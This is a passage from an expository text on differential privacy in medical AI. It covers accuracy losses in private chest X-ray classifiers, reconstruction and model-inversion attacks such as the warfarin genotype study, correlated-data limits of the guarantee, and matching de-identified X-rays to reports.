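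All this requires a list of the people each record concerns. An email's address fields provide one, but in medical records doctors mention relatives in free text, often without naming them. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with photographs, where someone would first have to identify the faces.

Genetic data makes it harder to separate one person's information from another's. Parents and children share half their genome, and the test by Homer and colleagues sometimes flagged the relatives of people who had contributed to a mixture. If four members of a family join a study that guarantees ε = 1 for each participant, the family has a guarantee of only ε = 4. The study could protect each family as a unit, but it would have to decide whether to include first cousins, who share about an eighth of their genome. A brother who never joined has no record in the data to protect,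 but his sisters' DNA still reveals a good deal about his.

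## Chest X-ray classifiers trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy lowers a model's diagnostic accuracy, whichever unit of privacy a hospital chooses. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) suggest that few developers of medical AI use differential privacy, probably in part because they worry about this loss. Researchers can measure the loss at a realistic scale because several hospitals have released large labelled collections of chest X-rays.

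The AUCs in this section measure diagnosis, not attacks. A "point" means 0.01 of AUC.

### How clipping and noise reduce accuracy

In a DP-SGD batch of 128 X-rays, with each gradient clipped to length C and σ = 1, the noise has standard deviation C in every direction. If all 128 gradients point the same way, their sum can reach 128C, and the noise barely changes it. A finding that occurs in 1% of X-rays has about one example in the batch, which contributes at most about C, so the noise can easily cancel or reverse its contribution. The noise averages out over many updates, but every update uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer can't simply train for longer.

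Clipping also hurts rare findings directly. Developers often compensate for rarity by giving positive examples more weight in the loss. With the weighting Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used for their X-ray classifiers, an X-ray with a finding present in 2% of the data counts 49 times as much as one without it. If the extra weight makes the gradient longer than C, clipping shortens it to C, which undoes part of the weighting.

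Small datasets need more noise for the same guarantee. With N records, batches of 128 and E passes through the data, each batch includes a given record with probability 128/N, and there are E × N/128 updates. Putting these into the approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ from the section on differential privacy gives

μ ≈ √(128E/N)/σ.

To keep μ the same, the noise level σ has to scale as 1/√N, so a hospital with 12,000 X-rays needs roughly three times as much noise as one with 138,000. Ziller and colleagues add that small datasets often need more passes through the data as well.

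In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, an early test on medical data, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays published by the US National Institutes of Health. The average AUC was 0.84 without differential privacy and 0.49, no better than guessing, with privacy at ε = 0.84. On handwritten digits, the same approach lowered accuracy by only five percentage points at ε = 2. The researchers also predicted outcomes for intensive-care patients from their hospital records. With privacy, a simple model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for deaths, which are rare, and from 0.69 to 0.60 for stays longer than three days, which are common.

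The X-ray models' average AUC was still only 0.51 at ε = 174,000, a privacy budget too large to give a useful guarantee. Much of the loss in performance must therefore have come from the way DP-SGD trained this particular network, rather than from the privacy requirement itself. Later work has done much better on the same images.

### Five starting points for one classifier

Much of the later improvement comes from the weights a network has before private training begins. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared five sets of starting weights on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in four countries. The network, which has 49.5 million weights, learned to recognise collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and X-rays with no finding. They trained it from each set of weights on each dataset, once without privacy and once at each of four privacy budgets, for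 a total of 125 models.

The table gives the AUC averaged over the five datasets, for the strictest and loosest of the four budgets.

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 | Points lost at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 11.8 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 17.8 |
| Trained on 1.7 billion web images without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 12.5 |
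| Trained on labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 5.1 |
| Trained on the same chest X-rays with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 7.3 |

A network trained from random weights learns almost nothing under any of these privacy budgets. A network already trained on chest X-rays does better because it needs only small changes to suit a new hospital, and the noise added for privacy disrupts small changes less.

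Average sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) show how these losses affect patients. Suppose 1,000 people have an X-ray and 100 of them have a certain finding. The model that started from chest X-rays finds 81 cases and raises 197 false alarms when trained without privacy, and finds 78 and raises 251 when trained at ε ≤ 1. The model that started from everyday photographs finds 79 cases and raises about 220 false alarms without privacy, and finds 67 and raises 368 with it. A radiologist might accept the first change in exchange for privacy, but the second private model misses a third of the cases and wrongly flags two in five healthy people.

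The table also shows that most of the loss comes from switching to private training at all. The model that started from chest X-rays loses about four points at ε ≤ 9 and only one more at ε ≤ 1, so a hospital that has accepted the first loss gains little accuracy from a looser budget. The budget matters more for the model that started from photographs, which loses 12 points at ε ≤ 9 and another six at ε ≤ 1.

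The choice of pretraining data mattered most for the smallest dataset, a Vietnamese collection with 12,000 training images. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on photographs lost 29 points on this dataset, about twice its average loss on the other four datasets, while the model pretrained on chest X-rays lost fewer than four points.

The comparison favours the network pretrained on chest X-rays in some ways. That network had already learned to recognise the same five findings before private training began, while the networks pretrained on photographs or web images had to learn them from scratch under noise. Seven of the 100 private runs performed best after a single pass through the data and got worse with further private training. All seven had started from chest X-rays. A hospital that wants to detect a disease no public model covers would not get this head start. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues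 also used a lower learning rate for the private runs that started from chest X-rays. They trained each configuration only once, so the results do not show how much the AUC would vary between runs.

The advantage of pretraining on chest X-rays also depends on the patient population. Models were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, with each dataset held out in turn. At ε ≤ 1, pretraining on chest X-rays gave the best results on four of the five held-out datasets. On the other, a German collection taken mainly in intensive care, it came second to pretraining on photographs, perhaps because the X-rays used for pretraining came from people who had visited an emergency department.

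### Recovering some of the loss

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that private models learn more than their predictions suggest. They took a model pretrained on photographs and then trained at ε = 1 on a Spanish dataset, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer without noise. The AUC rose from 0.745 to 0.825, compared with 0.888 for a model trained without differential privacy. More than half the loss in AUC therefore came from the last layer, which made poor use of what the earlier layers had learned. The gain was largest for pneumonia, at 10.6 points, compared with 5.6 for X-rays with no finding.

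A hospital could not simply copy this step, because retraining the last layer without noise exposes the patients again. The researchers left the question of how much privacy it loses to later work. But the result suggests that training fewer weights may help. In their comparison of starting points, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried LoRA, the small add-on that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for radiology reports, which reduced the number of trained weights from 49.5 million to 2.2 million. On the two datasets tested, LoRA with the chest X-ray start cut the performance loss at ε ≤ 1 from 3.8 points to 1.8 and from 5.5 to 2.5. It helped the model that started from photographs even more, by 10 points on average, but that model still did worse than the one that started from chest X-rays.

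### The patients behind the best starting point

The best starting weights were pretrained on 153,255 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, with no privacy protection for those patients. A hospital that fine-tunes these weights at ε ≤ 1 can guarantee its own patients' privacy, but an attacker could still look for a MIMIC-CXR patient in the published model. Ziller and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models from random weights. They call pretraining on non-public medical data "unacceptable" because those data could be just as private as the hospital's own.

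Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost when the MIMIC-CXR patients are protected too. They repeated the first stage with DP-SGD at ε = 7.93 for each X-ray. The second stage doesn't use the MIMIC-CXR records again, so it counts as post-processing and leaves that guarantee intact. The hospital's patients have a stricter guarantee than those in MIMIC-CXR, but both guarantees apply to each X-ray rather than to each patient.

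At ε ≤ 1 this lowers the score by another 4.9 points. A hospital that protects everyone therefore gets a model that scores 0.772, about 10 points below the best model trained without privacy. That is still four points better than starting from web images and 10 better than starting from photographs. If the hospital then trains without privacy, the privately pretrained weights do slightly worse than those from web images.

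Developers of medical models could release weights trained this way, with a stated ε, for hospitals to adapt. The guarantee would still cover the original training patients after adaptation, so each hospital would need to add protection only for its own patients. It is not yet known whether those weights would help with findings other than the five they were trained on.

### Results from 74 other studies

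Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They conclude that models can remain clinically acceptable at around ε = 10, especially for imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy at around ε = 1, with larger losses for small or varied datasets.

The performance lost to differential privacy varies widely between studies. In one chest X-ray study, accuracy was 93% without privacy, 91% at ε = 10 and 85% at ε = 1. For abdominal CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.993 at ε = 8 and to 0.92 at ε = 0.5. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3. So ε = 10 does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy, and the results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show that performance at ε ≤ 1 is not always much worse than at ε ≤ 9.

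The studies are also hard to compare because they use different measures and often report their privacy settings incompletely. The review could not determine how researchers had calculated the privacy budget for 8 of the 29 studies in its table of DP-SGD applications.

### Which patients lose the most accuracy

An average AUC can hide large losses for some patients. Only five of the studies in the review examined how private training affects different demographic groups, and Tayebi Arasteh led three of them. One of the three, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, found that private training on a large set of chest X-rays mostly did not widen performance gaps by age or sex.

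The newer comparison of starting points found larger gaps between age groups than between men and women. At ε ≤ 1, the average gap between the sexes was at most 1.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst of three age bands was 3.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the starting weights. For all the pretrained networks, patients aged 70 and over had the lowest average AUC. In the German dataset, half the X-rays come from patients over about 68, so a shortage of training examples can't fully explain their lower AUC. Chest X-ray classifiers also perform unevenly across age groups when trained without differential privacy.

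Private training slightly widened the age gap for the model pretrained on chest X-rays, from 3.9 to 4.4 points, and narrowed it for the model pretrained on photographs, from 6.6 to 6.2. The narrower gap did not help older patients, because private training made the photograph model worse for everyone. Its AUC in the worst group fell by 17.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the chest X-ray model. The randomly initialized model had the smallest gap because it performed close to chance in every group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst group's AUC next to the gap. They could not examine race because their lists of X-rays do not record it.

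In 2020, Suriyakumar and colleagues found no significant harm to minority groups on standard fairness measures, probably because accuracy had collapsed for everyone. They also estimated how much each training patient's record helped or harmed the prediction for each test patient. Under strict privacy, the records of Black patients lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients. If a group's records contribute less to the model, collecting more data from that group will also help the group less than it should.

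Training without differential privacy can also make a model less accurate for the people who contributed data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that including a patient's past records in the training data can shift a model's predictions on that patient's future records, even when their health has changed. For example, if a patient with several normal X-rays in the training data returns years later with pneumonia, the model could misdiagnose them, with no attacker involved. The usual test sets can't reveal this problem because no patient appears in both the training and test data. A differential privacy guarantee covering all of a patient's records would limit the shift.

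### The argument for a very large ε

Ziller and colleagues question whether medical models need strict privacy budgets. The standard guarantee covers an attacker who already has a patient's image and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. They consider this attack "arguably of very low practical relevance", because someone who has the data has little reason to attack the model. They expect patients to worry more about reconstruction, where an attacker rebuilds a training image without having seen it. For instance, a rebuilt head scan can show the outline of a face, which the attacker could match to photographs.

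The study trained models on three datasets that represent common situations in medical imaging. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 labels. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and the model had to identify which lesions needed immediate treatment. The third has 131 CT scans, on which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours.

For each budget they considered three attackers, which Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) describe more fully in a preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*:

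- The worst-case attacker can manipulate the training and has the target image itself. All that remains is to match it to what the training reveals.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the target image. This attacker does have a reconstruction program that either returns a perfect copy or fails, and has to decide which of the two happened.
- The realistic attacker runs the server in a federated project and can choose the model's design and training settings, but knows nothing about the images except facts such as their size.

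For the first two attackers, the researchers calculated a reconstruction bound, the largest share of training images that any such attacker could rebuild. They derived it from the privacy proof, using reasoning similar to that of Kulynych and colleagues. For the third, they ran an attack and counted an image as rebuilt if it was more than 80% similar to the original on a standard scale. The score in the table is a correlation between predictions and true labels, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

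| Dataset | ε | Diagnostic score | Bound, worst-case attacker | Bound, relaxed attacker | Rebuilt by the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 70.0 | 13% | 4.0% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No privacy | 71.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8 | 22% | 0.78% | 0% |
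| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | No privacy | 51.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the skin photographs, a privacy budget of ε = 10⁹ stopped the attack completely with no measurable loss of accuracy, while ε = 1 left a model barely better than guessing. The pattern was starker on the liver scans, where the overlap between predicted and true tumours was 28% without privacy, 30% at ε = 10⁹, 6% at ε = 20 and 1% at ε = 1. Ziller and colleagues argue that if a hospital can protect against reconstruction with almost no loss of accuracy, training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

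The bounds depend on the dataset as well as on ε. At ε = 8, the worst-case attacker could reconstruct at most 0.04% of the RadImageNet images, 1.2% of the skin photographs and 18% of the liver scans.

Another experiment suggests that ordinary privacy budgets stop real attacks too. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) tested reconstruction attacks on chest X-ray models trained at budgets up to ε = 10, and none of the rebuilt images showed any visible part of the originals. A program predicting patients' sex and age from images rebuilt at ε = 10 did no better than chance on sex and was off by 19 years on average on age.

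### Why so little noise stops reconstruction

A privacy budget of ε = 10⁹ gives no meaningful guarantee, because it allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(10⁹), a number with more than 400 million digits. The protection in the experiment comes from how the attack works.

The dishonest server adds a layer to the front of the network. Each unit in that layer calculates z = w·x + b from the image x. If the loss changes at a rate g as z increases, the gradient is gx for the weights w and g for b, so dividing the first by the second gives the original image x. The server also sets the batch size to one so that images don't overlap in the gradients. When it could not do this and RadImageNet training used its real batch size of 3,328, the attack rebuilt fewer than 5% of the images, even without differential privacy.

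Clipping the gradient and adding noise prevent the division from recovering a clear image. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, and the whole clipped gradient has length at most C, so a typical pixel's entry is no larger than about C/224, or 0.0045C. The noise in the skin experiment at ε = 10⁹ had a standard deviation of 0.02C, more than four times as large, so the server recovered mostly noise.

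Noise that hides every pixel of an unknown image can fail to hide whether a known image was used in training. Membership inference is far easier because an attacker who has the image can calculate the gradient it would produce and check whether the noisy gradient points that way. This check combines the evidence from all 50,000 pixels. The image's signal has length up to C in that direction and the noise is still 0.02C, so the results with and without the image can be 50 standard deviations apart after a single update.

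Even against reconstruction, the protection depends on the attack being simple. Ziller and colleagues judged each image by its single best reconstruction. But the private models for the skin photographs went through the data 100 times, so a server could in principle collect 100 noisy copies of the same picture and average them. This would reduce the noise tenfold and leave it smaller than the signal. The bound is 100%, so the proof doesn't rule this out. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the bound, and they warn against using their results to justify arbitrarily large budgets. They recommend a very large ε only as an alternative to no differential privacy.

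### Two papers with authors in common

Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis worked on both the paper by Ziller and colleagues and the 2026 audit by Knolle and colleagues. In the audit, they and their coauthors conclude that preventing membership attacks takes stronger protection than researchers had thought, with a guarantee for each patient and not only for each record.

The two papers differ on how often developers have to prevent membership attacks, not on the mathematics. Ziller and colleagues say that stricter budgets remain relevant wherever this is necessary. The argument for discounting these attacks assumes that an attacker who already has someone's record learns nothing new by finding out that it was in the training data. That holds for a general hospital's X-rays, but not for a cohort whose members all have the same disease, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

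Knolle and colleagues are also more optimistic about accuracy than this evidence supports. They write that models can have strong privacy guarantees with minimal loss of performance, citing four sources, including Ziller and colleagues. But in that paper, the loss is minimal only at privacy budgets (ε) of a billion or more. At ε = 1, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of its score, while the skin-lesion model kept less than a third.

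### Choosing ε

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the exact privacy budget, ε, a matter of policy. Researchers can calculate how likely an attack is to succeed and how accurate the model will be at each ε, but they cannot say how many missed cases of pneumonia a given reduction in risk is worth. Patients in the training data bear the privacy risk, while the missed diagnoses affect future patients, some of whom are also in the training data.

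The right privacy budget depends on what membership in the training set would reveal, who can see the model or its updates, how many patients the hospital has, and whether suitable starting weights exist. For a general chest X-ray model trained on 100,000 images, membership reveals little, so reconstruction is the larger concern and a loose budget could be defended. But if the hospital starts from weights trained on chest X-rays, a strict budget lowers performance by only about one point more than ε ≤ 9 does, which makes the looser budget hard to justify. Without good starting weights, a strict budget lowers performance much more. If the hospital would then otherwise use no differential privacy, Ziller and colleagues' advice to use a very loose budget is sound, provided that the hospital doesn't tell patients that a budget of a billion hides their participation.

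Differential privacy is hardest to use for a clinic that trains on a few thousand patients with one disease. Knowing that a patient was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis, so the clinic needs a privacy budget near 1 for each patient, and a budget that small reduces accuracy most on small datasets. Starting from weights trained on similar images might make the model usable, and training fewer weights would help. If neither is enough, the clinic can collect more data, restrict the model to internal use, or not release it.

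## A warfarin dosing model and the inferences the guarantee does not cover

A classifier's AUC does not measure what its extra mistakes do to patients. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied models that choose a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic markers and clinical facts, and examined how training them privately affects strokes, bleeding and deaths. It also showed how someone who knows a patient's dose can run such a model in reverse to guess the markers. Critics replied that most of what this attack reveals would come out even if the patient's record had never been in the data, and that differential privacy was never meant to prevent it.

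### A dose that depends on genes

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent clots and strokes, for instance in people with an irregular heartbeat. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, so doctors usually start everyone on the same dose. They then adjust it over weeks or months using the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The INR is about 1 without the drug and should be between 2 and 3 for most people who take it.

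Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference in warfarin dose between patients. At one marker in VKORC1, each of a person's two copies is either G or A, so a person has G/G, A/G or A/A. CYP2C9 has three variants, so a person has one of six combinations. Fredrikson and colleagues cite research in which these two genes, age and height together account for 54% of the variation in dose.

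Fredrikson and colleagues used data that an international consortium had collected from warfarin patients at 21 sites in nine countries. Researchers can obtain this dataset freely, so it stood in for hospital data that has to stay private. Fredrikson's team trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for testing. The model multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results to predict the stable dose, at which the patient's INR settles in the right range.

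### Running the model in reverse

The attacker wants to know a patient's VKORC1 type. They know the patient's stable dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. They can query the model, and they know its typical error and how common each characteristic is in the population, which studies often publish. The attack, called model inversion, has four steps:

1. The attacker lists every combination of the facts they don't know, including the genetic markers.
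2. The model predicts a dose for each combination.
3. The attacker gives each combination a weight, which is large if its characteristics are common and its predicted dose is close to the patient's real one.
4. The attacker adds up the weights for each VKORC1 type and picks the type with the largest total.

Suppose the three types are equally common and that, for a patient of this age and build, the model predicts 3 mg a day for A/A, 4.5 mg for A/G and 6 mg for G/G, with a typical error of 1.5 mg. If the patient takes 6.5 mg, the three types have probabilities of about 5%, 29% and 66%, so the attacker guesses G/G.

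On the real data, always guessing the most common VKORC1 type is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about five percentage points below a model trained specifically to predict the type. The attack failed on CYP2C9, where always guessing the most common combination is right 75% of the time and even a model trained specifically to predict the combination did no better than that guess.

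### Simulated trials of private models

Fredrikson and colleagues then repeated the attack on models built with two differentially private methods. The first, the functional mechanism, trains a regression privately. The total squared error of a linear regression is a polynomial in the weights whose coefficients are sums over patients. The method adds noise to those coefficients and then finds the weights that minimise the noisy polynomial. The second, private histograms, counts the patients with each combination of characteristics, adds noise to the counts and generates an artificial dataset from them. Anyone can then train an ordinary regression on that dataset.

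To find out what the noise would do to patients, they simulated a clinical trial modelled on a real one. It drew patients from the 853 who were not in the training data and gave each of them three treatments:

- **Standard:** 10 mg a day for the first two days, whatever the patient's genes.
- **Genetic:** twice the dose predicted by the ordinary model for the first two days.
- **Private:** the same, with the prediction from a private model.

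From the third day, each simulated patient's dose followed a standard schedule based on INR readings. The dosing model's prediction still scaled the dose until day 7, and from day 8 to day 90 all three groups followed the same rules. A mathematical model of how the body absorbs and responds to warfarin simulated each patient's daily INR. Fredrikson and colleagues converted these values into risks of stroke, bleeding and death using figures from earlier research on real patients.

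The table compares the private models with the standard treatment. The attack column is for VKORC1 and the functional mechanism.

| ε | Attack | Risk with the functional mechanism | Risk with private histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Little better than guessing | Higher for stroke, bleeding and death | Higher for all three |
| 1 | About 5 points better than guessing | Higher for all three | Higher for all three |
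| 5 | Better on training patients than on others | Higher for all three | Higher for stroke and death, no significant rise in bleeding |
| 20 and 100 | Close to the attack on the ordinary model | Lower for stroke and death, no significant change in bleeding | Lower for all three |

The largest increase in risk was 26%. No privacy budget both protected against the attack and benefited patients. At ε = 5 or below, patients were better off with no model. A hospital could avoid the extra deaths by giving the standard dose, which uses no patient data and so leaks none. The benefit at larger budgets is also less certain than it appears in the table, since randomised trials had not yet confirmed that using genetic information to set the dose helps patients.

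The private histograms leaked more about VKORC1 than the functional mechanism did at every ε, and attacks on them were up to 63% accurate. A developer who compared only the privacy budgets would have missed this difference.

### What the attack learns about people outside the data

In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson described the ideal as no increase in harm to patients and "a significant reduction in the ability of the attacker to guess genotype". But an accurate dosing model has to capture the link between VKORC1 and the dose, and anyone who knows that link can use it to guess a patient's genotype from their dose.

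Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, responded to inference attacks on machine learning in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists alongside the warfarin study. In comments under Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty's blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, he explained that the guarantee hides data that comes from each individual, but not data about them. He described it as a promise that nothing bad will happen to people because they took part.

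Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. Suppose the study followed 2,000 smokers, including Mary, and 300 developed cancer, a rate of 15%. If Mary, who is healthy, had refused to take part, the rate would have been 300 out of 1,999, or 15.01%. Her insurer would have raised her premium anyway, because the finding applies to her whether or not she is in the data. Mary also benefits from the finding, which leads her to join a stop-smoking programme. The example is now standard in teaching the subject, and Dwork and Roth (2014) use a version of it in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

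In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter guarantee, under which nobody could learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. This would rule out science, and Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet the standard. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applies the same argument to model inversion. If training uncovers a link between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition, the link holds for the whole population, including people unknown to the model's developer. The developer can't protect them by choosing different training records or a different training method. Shokri and colleagues therefore measure only what a model reveals about its training patients beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

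Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on the ordinary model for patients in the training data and patients outside it, and it guessed VKORC1 correctly about three percentage points more often for those in the training data. Of the 22 points by which the attack beat guessing, about 19 therefore did not depend on whether a patient's record was used in training. The other three are a leak about the people who contributed their records, and it persisted when the researchers split the data in other ways. With the functional mechanism at ε = 1 or below, they could no longer detect it. Differential privacy worked as intended, and Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not explicitly meant to protect attributes such as genotype.

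### A better private model and a stronger attack

At small budgets the functional mechanism also removed all or most of the other 19 points, because its noise had ruined the model, as later work on the same data showed. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) trained the regression with a penalty on large weights, which limits how far one patient can move the result, and then added noise to the finished weights. They report a model almost as accurate as the ordinary one at ε = 0.1, with much lower simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death than under the functional mechanism. The trade-off between privacy and patients' lives in the 2014 study thus came largely from the private methods available at the time.

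The attack became more successful, however. At ε = 0.2 the two methods compare as follows.

| | Functional mechanism | Noise added to finished weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the dose | 22.57 | 1.82 |
| Attack accuracy on VKORC1 | 35% | 45% |

An accuracy of 35% is no better than always guessing the most common type. The figures for the newer method come from an idealised version whose settings the researchers chose by looking at the training data, which a real private model could not do without weakening its privacy guarantee. A version with settings fixed in advance gave very similar results.

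Wu and colleagues ran this attack only on patients who were not in the training data. Their records had not influenced the model, so no privacy budget could have protected them. For a patient who was in the data, ε = 0.2 limits the chance that an attacker guesses her type correctly to e^0.2, or 1.22, times what it would be if the model had trained on someone else's record instead. If that chance is 45%, it can rise to at most 55%, but the guarantee does not limit the 45% itself.

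In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and raised the share of the available training data they used from 10% to 90%. The model's error fell from 5.05 to 2.9, and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. Each patient was a smaller part of the data, but the model had learned the link between gene and dose better. Wu and colleagues prove that this effect holds generally, not just for warfarin.

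### Harm without participation

If an employer learns that a patient has a risky gene variant, the harm to her is the same whether it was inferred from her own record or from the records of 2,644 strangers. The harm may even be worse in the second case, because she had no chance to refuse. Wu and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that some medical professionals worry about model inversion, and they consider the privacy implications of their own results an open question.

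McSherry doubts that an inference violates someone's privacy if people could make it without that person's data. This is partly a dispute over a word, but it affects what a hospital should do. A smaller ε reduces harm that comes from taking part, but it reduces harm from a true pattern only by making the model worse, which hurts patients who need the right dose. Instead, the hospital can keep the model away from people who would misuse it, limit who can see the clues they need (here the patient's dose), or not look for the pattern. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that strict access control may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness conflict.

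Withholding one warfarin model would have achieved little, because scientists had published more than 50 papers on gene-based dosing by early 2013 and an attacker could have used another model. The case for withholding is stronger when a model is the first to reveal a link, such as one between an easily observed trait and a serious inherited disease. A privacy budget does not help decide whether to publish such a finding.

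The strongest criticism of differential privacy concerns how people describe it. "The model is differentially private" can easily sound like a promise that nobody will learn anything about a patient from the model. Patients who agree to share their data on that understanding have been given an inaccurate description.

### When one record reveals another

Some facts are shared by a few related people, which places them between a pattern that covers a whole population and a fact found only in one person's record. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that such correlations can lead to privacy breaches even under differential privacy. The abstract of a talk on the work, UMass Amherst's *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, gives social networks and tables released alongside exact statistics as examples.

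Suppose an infection is so contagious that either all ten residents of a care home have it or none do. The home publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, so the published count is typically off by about two. An attacker who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and who guesses that everyone is infected if the published count is above 5 and that no one is otherwise, is right 96% of the time. Someone who looked only at ε might have expected at most 62% accuracy, the limit for detecting one record.

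Suppose one resident refuses to let the home count her. The true number becomes 0 or 9, and an attacker who moves the threshold to 4.5 is still right 95% of the time about whether she is infected. Her participation changed the attacker's accuracy by one percentage point, so the guarantee holds, but it is of almost no use to her.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem shows that other privacy methods have the same problem as differential privacy. Machanavajjhala's lecture slides for Duke University (2012) state it for any procedure whose output is informative enough to tell k possible datasets apart almost every time. For any secret with k possible answers, the data could have come about in a way that makes all the answers equally likely beforehand, yet the output almost always reveals the right one. This can happen because each answer could go with a different one of the k datasets, as "everyone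 is infected" goes with a count of 10. A method that protects every secret under every possible correlation must therefore produce useless output, and any stronger promise has to rest on assumptions about how the data are related.

Mittal and colleagues proposed such a guarantee, called dependent differential privacy, which adds more noise when records are correlated. They had shown on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, that an attacker could use users' friendships to infer their locations from differentially private answers. Their method requires an estimate of how strongly the records in each pair depend on each other. Overestimating it is safe but adds unnecessary noise, and they leave underestimates to later work.

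Protecting groups of patients together could make sense for households or close relatives. It can't hide the link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose, because that link connects every patient's record to every other's, and enough noise to hide it would make the model useless.

McSherry objected to the claim in Mittal and colleagues' post that differential privacy assumes independent records. The guarantee holds however the records are related. Mittal replied that in many real datasets, including genetic ones that contain a close relative's DNA, withholding one's own data does not keep one's information secret, so users may not get the protection they expect. McSherry accepted this but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect their own genome. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about who should decide whether to reveal information that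 a family shares.

### Matching X-rays to reports

A more recent experiment shows the same limit with images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned BioViL-T, the X-ray and report model described in the section on patients with several records, to test whether someone could use such models to match de-identified X-rays to reports held elsewhere.

In this scenario, a hospital publishes X-rays without names but restricts access to the reports. The attacker has reports from the same population, along with each patient's sex and age, but doesn't know which report belongs to which X-ray. For each X-ray, the attacker keeps only the reports with the same sex, five-year age band and projection (the direction in which the beam passed through the body). The model scores how well each of these reports fits the image. The attacker then ranks the X-rays by the gap between the best and second-best scores,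 and trusts only the matches with the largest gaps.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested eight public models on three datasets. The share of correct matches, shown in the table, was highest for MedSigLIP-448, a medical model, on ReXGradient-160K, a dataset from 70 institutions.

| Attack on ReXGradient-160K | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model alone, all X-rays | 0.40% |
| Model alone, 100 most confident matches | 2.0% |
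| Sex, age band and projection alone, 100 X-rays with the fewest candidate reports | 25% |
| Model with all three attributes, all X-rays | 5.9% |
| Model with all three attributes, 100 most confident matches | 67.68% |
| The same, with the year of the scan as well | 99% |

The 67.68% precision depends on favourable conditions. It comes from a test portion of 24,587 studies, in which an X-ray typically had 327 candidate reports left after filtering. When the attacker had to search the reports of all 123,100 studies in the dataset, precision fell to 37.23%. With the smaller collection, errors in 5% of each attribute cut it to 41%. It fell to 56% when the correct report was missing for a quarter of the X-rays, and the size of the gap did not indicate that a report was missing. The attacker also needs a large set of restricted reports, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not measure how often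 anyone has one. Even at 37% precision, however, the attacker learns something about each patient.

They then tested whether training could make a model less useful to the attacker. They compared their private version of BioViL-T with the public model and with a version fine-tuned without privacy. The table gives the share of the 100 most confident matches that were correct when the attack used all three attributes.

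| Version of BioViL-T | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | ReXGradient-160K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 22% | 2% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned with privacy (ε = 1.99 per image) | 47% | 14% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 63% | 24% | 52% |

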